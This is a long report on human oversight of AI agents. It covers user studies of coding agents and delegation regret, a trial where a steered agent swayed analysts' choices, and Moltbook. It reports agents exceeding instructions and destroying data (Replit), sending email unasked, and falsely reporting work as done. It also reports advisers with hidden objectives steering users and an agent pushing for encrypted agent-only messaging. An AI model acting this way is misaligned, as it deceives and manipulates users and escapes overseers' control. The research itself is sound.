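Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version, but he later found that the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage instead of relying on it.

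He described the agent as lying, but ignorance would explain its claim about rollback just as well. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documents. An agent's description of itself is only as accurate as its information about its own setup, and the agent may sound equally confident when it has none. The settings page that lists an agent's connections is better evidence of what the agent can do.

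### Regret after a successful task

A user can also expect to be asked without ever having said so. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term "delegation regret" for a user's unhappiness that an agent did something without authorization, even though it did it well. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

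| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the students first, and all 20 raised this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Yet they didn't think the task needed much supervision. They rated that need at 2.60, not significantly different from the other tasks. They wanted the agent to stop and ask, but saw little need to watch it. Someone with that preference may well look away and wait to be asked, even when the agent is going to act without asking.

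It is less clear that the agent overstepped its authorization. The task was to write and send the email. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Lemkin and Yue had told their agents to wait, whereas these students expected the agent to wait but had not put that in their instructions. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the discontent may have been about the email itself.

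The schedule is a clearer example of regret over a successful task. OpenClaw answered the students but also saved a file to their folder, and 8 of the 20 mentioned being surprised. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the extra file.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users care more about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than about how much is at stake. Few students wanted the agent to ask before checking their files, even though choosing the wrong file to submit would have been worse than sending a clumsy email. But in the file task the agent only gave advice, which the students could check before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, and the email task was the first in which the agent's actions affected another person.

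### What users did afterwards

Some users respond by supervising the agent closely. The title of Mittal and colleagues' paper echoes a Reddit user who babysits most of the agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. A survey participant whose agent had gone beyond the task discarded all its changes and redid the fix by hand. This person now reviews every change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary, but is still somewhat likely to delegate again.

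Others restrict what the agent can reach. Survey participants often proposed this for failures involving autonomy, but it was more popular among those who had only imagined a failure. Those who had experienced one leaned towards checking the work by hand and changing the instructions. New instructions were the most common remedy overall, making up 36% of proposals. They make sense if the original request was vague, but much less if the agent ignored or lost a clear one, as in Lemkin's case and probably Yue's.

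Of the 20 students, 15 asked for better previews of what the agent was about to do and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, though people who have such prompts tend to approve nearly all of them. Nine would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and none ruled out using it altogether.

Few users seem to stop using agents altogether after a failure, but these studies could easily miss those who do. Lemkin was using Replit again by July 19, the day he reported that the rollback had worked. In the survey, people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate in future than people who had not. Bypassing security controls was the strongest deterrent, with willingness to delegate again averaging 2.14 out of 5. However, Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, so people who had quit because of a failure were unlikely to be in the sample.

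## Programmers checking an agent's finished code

After an agent has failed them, many users decide to check its work before accepting it. For programmers, this usually means reading or testing code that the agent has already finished. They can take their time, unlike someone facing a permission prompt in the middle of a task. But they can still wrongly conclude that the code is correct. In an experiment from October 2026, programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code, and they were usually confident about the code they got wrong.

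### The silent-defect experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The participants' average age was 25, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. For each task, they read a brief listing the requirements, then asked the agent to write one function. The agent put its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

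The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, returning to the brief or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

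### The billing task, from edit to hand-off

One task asked for a function that calculates each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. A member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund (invented amounts) should have a total of zero, but this code would give $40.

The participant runs the automatic checks, and the code passes. If she hands it over now, it will still contain the defect. Rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its code might not expose the problem. She could reasonably test a cancelled charge, but the code handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, she has to test a refund or read the code that handles refunds. She then has to notice that $40 is the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again.

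Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it, the best result for any task.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges two classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops a member who attends a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
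| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed close to 4. The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it is a poor estimate of the share of defects programmers catch in general.

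### Where the checking stopped

Most testers in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts approved a dangerous command, perhaps without reading it. These programmers, by contrast, did something to evaluate the code, beyond running the required checks, in 65 of the 71 cases. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
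| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted evaluation | 26 |
| Fixed it without one | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. In another five, the participant misread the available evidence. The four participants who recognized a defect but failed to fix it did not mistakenly believe the code was sound, at least at that point.

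After seeing their first results, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements. One participant said that failing a task had led them to suspect "a trap in the questions", but few programmers get a warning like that at work.

### Confidence, time and skill

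In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Confidence fell only slightly in the second round, even though they had seen their results by then.

This confidence may have been more reasonable than it looks. The experiment contained as many silent defects as correct solutions, so half of the agent's code that initially passed the checks was wrong. If only one in ten passing functions were wrong in a programmer's ordinary work (an invented figure), trusting passing code would be right nine times out of ten. Participants may have come to the experiment expecting passing code to be usually correct, though their first-round results gave them a reason to revise that expectation.

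The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings mainly reflected changes within one person, so they were little use for comparing programmers, but a programmer who feels less thorough than usual has a reason to check the code again.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, but only one of the 12 fixed its defect.

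Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Regular users may learn how to get work out of an agent without learning to spot its mistakes, especially if they never find out about the ones they miss.

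### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but that the effect fades after a single success. This would resemble a return to complacency.

The numbers are too small to establish this, because six people account for all 11 cases in the second group. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive.

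Fading vigilance also doesn't fully explain the gap. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure briefly made people more careful, their success rate should have risen above 39% and then returned to it. It rose only to 50% and then fell to 9%, and much of the gap comes from that unusually poor result.

### What the programmers may have believed

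Many participants seem to have treated a passed check as if the agent had verified its own work. If so, they overestimated the agent's self-sufficiency, since someone still had to test what the checks left out. This is an inference, because the study measured participants' confidence in the finished code, not their beliefs about the agent. One participant came close to expressing this belief, saying, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another had asked the agent to handle the edge cases, the unusual inputs on which code often fails.

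Only six cases relied on the required checks alone, so the inference needs qualifying. In the others, people apparently thought some further checking was worthwhile and then overestimated what it had shown. In the earlier model of when a user looks, *d* is the chance that looking would catch the harm. A user who overestimates *d* is more willing to look but also stops too soon, because finding nothing seems to show that there is no harm.

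Some participants may not have had a false belief. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. In interviews before the experiment, a regular AI user said they knew accepting unchecked work was bad, and called it "more of a discipline problem".

A passed check is weak evidence that an agent has verified its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written about their work in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged such claims, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. The tests didn't check where the code went.

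The 37% includes minor false claims, so it is not a failure rate for the work itself. For example, one agent created four files as asked but then reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Many programmers evidently know that agents' reports can be wrong, but that doesn't tell them which requirement to test.

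### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. They describe four kinds of oversight work:

- A priori control is what developers do before giving the agent a task, such as writing standing instructions or listing things it must never delete.
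- Co-planning means working out a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in. The developers rarely did this, perhaps because most of their tasks were short.
- Post hoc review means reading, testing and correcting the finished work.

The experiment mostly tested how well participants reviewed finished code, so it left out some of the most useful things developers do. Because the researchers had planted the defects, participants couldn't have prevented them with a better plan. At work, a developer might prevent the billing defect by specifying beforehand how the code should handle refunds.

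The interviews also suggest the participants' shortcuts are common among professionals. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary or assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan. One thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they might not need to read the code at all.

That would work only if people could tell good tests from bad ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, short statements of what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not improve their accuracy overall, and poor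 explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

The interviewed developers reviewed code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would expect him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. A third released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said "they looked legit", but he admitted that he was not qualified to judge Go code.

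### A correct number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group.

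The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the margin the team had set and passed. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong result.

A lead researcher on the project also described an error that is harder to see. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list as zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label on a video of a walking fly can shift by one frame. The code runs normally and the graph still looks plausible. His quick test for bigger mistakes was to check that the traces of the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks, but they would still alternate if every label were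 one frame off.

These scientists were evaluating agents, so examining the procedure was part of their job. Someone using an agent for routine analysis has less reason to examine it, and doing so can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

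### Whether programmers check more carefully on their own projects

The best evidence that programmers check an agent's code comes from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), which observed 13 experienced developers using agents on tasks they had chosen themselves. The nine who were working within their expertise all carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who were doing unfamiliar work, did not necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did.

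The developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Nobody had planted defects in the code, so the study shows that the developers reviewed it but not how many defects they would have caught. Participants in the experiment also reviewed code, but they missed most of the defects.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 52% of surveyed developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

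Records of real use suggest that some people review much less. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions between users and coding agents, found that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. The users may have read all of it before saving it, but an automatic scanner found security weaknesses in this kind of code at about 3.2 times the rate for code that people and agents had written together. Lighter review or differences between the projects could explain the higher rate.

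The experiment probably understates how carefully experienced developers check important code in a field they know well. They have more at stake than its participants, and they can prevent some defects by planning. The experiment's results may be more accurate for prototypes and code in unfamiliar languages. But checking was easier in the experiment than it usually is, because each participant had one short function and a written list of everything it should do. At work, a defect may be in any of a dozen changed files, and nobody may have written down the requirement it breaks.

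## Analysts who took an agent's choices for their own

If a programmer misses a defect in an agent's code, someone else can find it by checking the code against the requirements, but expert work also involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations and gives advice, while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In an experiment published that October, the agent was told to favor an option selected by coin flip, and analysts mostly chose that option. Many apparently underestimated the agent's role, since about half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

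### The farm study

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect. The analysts worked with Claude Code for an invented client, a farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, based on whether it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, the board did not define productivity.

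Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions each analyst had to make.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
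| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in the enrolled farms after joining with the change in the other farms over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for other differences between them. A competent analyst could defend either method here, and the same is true of the other choices.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, and also told it to stay honest, not to distort data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent a side.

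### How one choice can change the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first decision can matter. Suppose farms outside the service harvest 5,000 kilograms of grain per hectare and spend $1,000 per hectare on running costs, or 5 kilograms per dollar. The service recommends more fertilizer, so otherwise identical farms that join harvest 5,300 kilograms and spend $1,050 per hectare.

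| | Without the service | With the service | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare | 5,000 kg | 5,300 kg | +6% |
| Yield per dollar of operating cost | 5.00 kg | 5.05 kg | +1% |

An analyst who measures yield per hectare reports a gain of 6%, which is above the board's threshold and favors extending the service. Another who measures yield per dollar reports a gain of 1%, which favors stopping it. Both calculations are correct. Yield per hectare is the more useful measure if the farms are short of land, and yield per dollar is more useful if they are short of money.

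新智元 reports that each of the four analytical choices in the trial could move the estimate by several percentage points. Because the threshold was only 3% to 4%, whoever made those choices had a large influence on the recommendation.

### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched it about half the time, because a coin flip determined the agent's option. An 86% rate would result if the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% independently, matching the agent by chance in half of those.

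Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated four effects of the agent's lean (the side it favored). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lean had no effect.

| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which analytical option the analyst chose | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether an analyst who had taken a side switched | +53 | below 0.001 |
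| Which policy the analyst recommended | +17 | 0.069 |
| Whether the recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The 17-point effect on the recommendation was not statistically significant, but with only 50 people the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent could also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

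Changes in method don't always change the conclusion, as they did in the farm task. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), coding agents tested a hypothesis with either a neutral or a biased prompt. The biased prompt noticeably changed how the agents designed their analyses, but had little effect on their conclusions. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs with the biased prompt and 2 with the neutral one, and OpenAI's Codex in 4 and 3, differences small enough to be due to chance. The farm task was unusually sensitive because its possible estimates fell on both sides of the board's threshold. An analyst with a result far from any threshold could accept all of an agent's choices and still reach the same conclusion.

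### Why this is not ordinary overreliance

Researchers usually call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong recommendation. Automation bias is also easiest to measure when the aid is wrong, as when Skitka's students followed an aid that the gauges contradicted. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this approach needs a right answer to compare people's decisions with, and the farm task had none for its five decisions.

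Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In financial scenarios, these advisers raised the preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, and most people still called them helpful. The researchers could count these changes as harm because they had designed one option in each scenario to be the best. The farm trial had no such option, so an analyst could follow the agent on every decision and hand in a report with nothing wrong in it.

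The agent may even have improved the analysts' technical work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time was also shorter, at 65 minutes instead of 90. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 says they had chosen to, so differences between the two groups could explain much of the gap. By contrast, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test, those who delegated more completed more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions.

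Advising analysts to rely less on the agent could make their work worse if the agent does improve the parts of a task that have right answers. The analyst needs to rely on it for the code and still notice when it has made a choice she should have made herself.

Who makes a choice can matter even when both options are sound. Suppose a board asks three analysts for independent opinions on what to measure, and all three use agents that favor yield per hectare. If each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time, all three will agree about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each picked one of the two options at random. The board would probably take their agreement as evidence for yield per hectare, when it mostly reflects the agents' shared preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

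Human researchers also make different choices with the same data. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 research teams each complete the same causal task three times to measure how much these choices affect the results. When teams disagree, readers can at least see that the answer depends on the method, but they could miss this if the teams all used the same agent.

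### Whether the analysts were persuaded

The analysts may simply have found the agent's arguments convincing. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the agent gave honest reasons for options that an expert could defend. People who change their minds after hearing a good argument from a colleague are usually still considered to be thinking for themselves. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, as they might well do if persuaded.

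The coin flips make it unlikely that the analysts had weighed both sides equally, because they usually chose whichever option they had heard the case for. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, and the analysts often didn't ask. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If that figure covers the same decisions as the 86%, then in at least a quarter of all decisions the analysts followed the agent without doing either. Some of them may have thought it over without typing anything.

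Timing probably helped the agent too. In 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgment toward the first figure or proposal they hear.

But speaking first can't be the whole explanation, because many analysts gave up an opinion they already had. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with a position they had taken and, given the 53-point effect, only about 7% of the time when it agreed. Some presumably heard an argument they hadn't considered, and others may have given way because the agent sounded sure or because arguing would have taken time.

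Herdağdelen and colleagues do not establish whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. A study could test this by having an agent state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed it just as often, the arguments could not have been the main cause.

Whether the analyst was persuaded matters to a board that wants to question her, because a persuaded analyst can give reasons that she believes. It matters less for judging whether the choice was hers, because the coin flip determined which reasons she heard. If the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have defended the other option.

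### What the analysts said about who decided

On the most direct measure of their beliefs, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been partly right, because the agent's lean had no clear direct effect on the recommendation. But they seem to have overlooked that the recommendation depended on an estimate, and that the choices behind the estimate mostly matched the agent's lean.

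When asked to justify their choices, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any answer. This is weak evidence of what they believed, because professionals normally justify a method by giving reasons for it, without saying who suggested it. An analyst could know that the agent had proposed yield per hectare and still write only that land was scarce. The figure is better evidence that a client could learn little about the agent's role from the justifications.

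The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting doesn't explain the omissions. Differences in confidence don't explain them either, since those who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

Experts can also misjudge other influences on their work. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the valuations of both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the real estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighborhood and their professional judgment. In the farm trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the AI agent influenced analysts, according to IT之家, though 50 analysts are too few to rule out a modest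 difference.

The trial also raises the question of how well records of ordinary use show who made a choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. The model credited users with about 70% of planning decisions, which include the choice of approach, and about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. But a transcript shows who stated a choice, and the agent may have just talked the user into it. Users may therefore make fewer than 70% of planning decisions in practice. This is an inference, and the model may have allowed for some such cases.

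### How far the result applies

The trial's main limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary user's agent might mention both options or choose one without arguing for it, and people might follow it less often. The trial therefore probably overstates how strongly a typical agent argues for an option, but not the chance that it prefers one. KIberblick reports that when an agent did the same task without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

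The client was fictional, the data were synthetic, and the trial used one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Analysts might have questioned the agent more if their reputations had depended on the result, or if they had worked with farms for years and had firm views about which measure to use. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, but just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

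Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't see the results and then choose the analysis that makes them most striking. Late registration weakens that protection, but it could hardly produce a 72-point effect in a trial that assigned the agent's side at random. It is a bigger concern for borderline results such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation, where a different analysis might have moved the p-value across the usual 0.05 cutoff.

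### When an expert vouches for the work

Clients normally take an expert's signature on a report, whether company custom or the law requires it, as evidence that the expert judged the work independently. According to KIberblick, the researchers conclude that such signatures are becoming less reliable evidence of this. A second reviewer who looks only for errors won't solve the problem, because there may be no error to find. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development with agents, likewise warns that an approval record alone can't show that a person evaluated the alternatives.

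Knowing what the agent did isn't enough either. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who hands off data analysis needs to understand which methods the agent used. Most of the analysts in the trial remembered their decisions well, so they could probably have met that standard.

Turner, who writes about data analysis, sets a stricter standard. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. The analysts could have met the first requirement by repeating the agent's arguments, as most of them did. The second is harder to meet that way because the analyst has to work out what the other options would have shown. Four choices with two options each make sixteen versions of the farm analysis, and an agent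 could run them all. If, hypothetically, nine versions favored the service and seven did not, the analyst would know that her recommendation depended on the method and could tell the board.

The researchers suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for each option. Asking first would at least leave a record of what the expert thought before the agent spoke. The expert might not hold that view for long, since analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. *Everything but the Software* proposes that people write down the alternatives and their own reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation, but it did not test the idea. This record would be more useful if the expert wrote it before seeing the agent's arguments, because those arguments might change the expert's view.

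The client can also leave fewer choices open. If the board had defined productivity, neither the analyst nor the agent would have had to choose what to measure. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that clearer requests help. It gave agents the same kind of analysis under different framings, without pushing them toward a method. With the model GLM-5.2, conclusions under two opposing framings differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate. It fell to 54 when the prompt also identified measurements taken after the exposure under study, which can distort the result if an analyst adjusts for them. More than half of the gap remained even with these detailed instructions.

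## Moltbook and other systems that people believed ran without humans

Many analysts in the farm trial overlooked how much their agent had decided. Outside observers often make the opposite mistake and overestimate a system's autonomy, because they see what it does but not the people who set it up, prompt it or help it. In early 2026, observers made this mistake about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and Waymo's driverless taxis. After learning about these people, some observers overcorrected and concluded that humans were doing everything.

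### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that its founder, Matt Schlicht, had told his own agent to create a social network just for bots. The site works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software described earlier.

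Within days, posts from agents' accounts discussed the agents' own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the agents were "self-organizing". Both seem to have assumed that the agents chose what to post and wrote it themselves.

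The security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple web request.

The number of owners shows that the number of agents was a poor measure of how many people were taking part. Critics often cite it as proof that humans were behind the posts, but it is weak evidence of who wrote them, since someone with 88 agents is less likely to be writing each one's posts than someone with a single agent.

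Evidence about particular posts is more useful. Karpathy shared a post calling for spaces where humans couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a human pretending to be a bot had written it. An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, which alarmed some human commentators. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* points out that the agent's user had created the messaging app it preferred.

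Most human influence was probably less direct. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. Moltbook also gave agents a file of suggested topics, such as something they had helped their human with that day. An agent could therefore post without anyone telling it to, but on a subject a person had chosen.

### A study of posting times

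Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate accounts that ran by themselves from accounts that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, which Moltbook's instructions set to intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that human prompting would make the timing irregular.

The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. The study covered 55,932 accounts over the site's first two weeks.

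| Score | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1 | human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the method's accuracy is unknown. Some errors are predictable. A person who puts dictated posts on a timer looks autonomous. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts at random half the time scores about 0.7, which is "unclear", even if no human is involved. The accounts classified as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times.

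A shutdown in the middle of the study may have caused a larger error. Moltbook went offline after the security breach. Li says the shutdown lasted about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with 20 gaps before the shutdown and 20 after it. A 44-hour gap raises its score from 0 to about 1.25, so a perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. In the few days after the restart, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous, about three times the overall share.

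Li's collection of posts also looks incomplete. Li gathered 226,938 posts up to February 10 and describes them as the complete public record, but Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 up to February 8 and estimated that the site held about 717,500. Missing posts would make accounts that post at regular intervals look irregular.

Li treats the shutdown as the main test of the method. Every owner had to reconnect their agent afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. But Li says elsewhere that the timer-driven agents came back first. Even if the irregular accounts returned first, that shows only that their owners were paying attention, not that they wrote the posts.

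The study's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six originating accounts could be classified, and 15.3% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four classified accounts picked at random would also include none that were autonomous about half the time.

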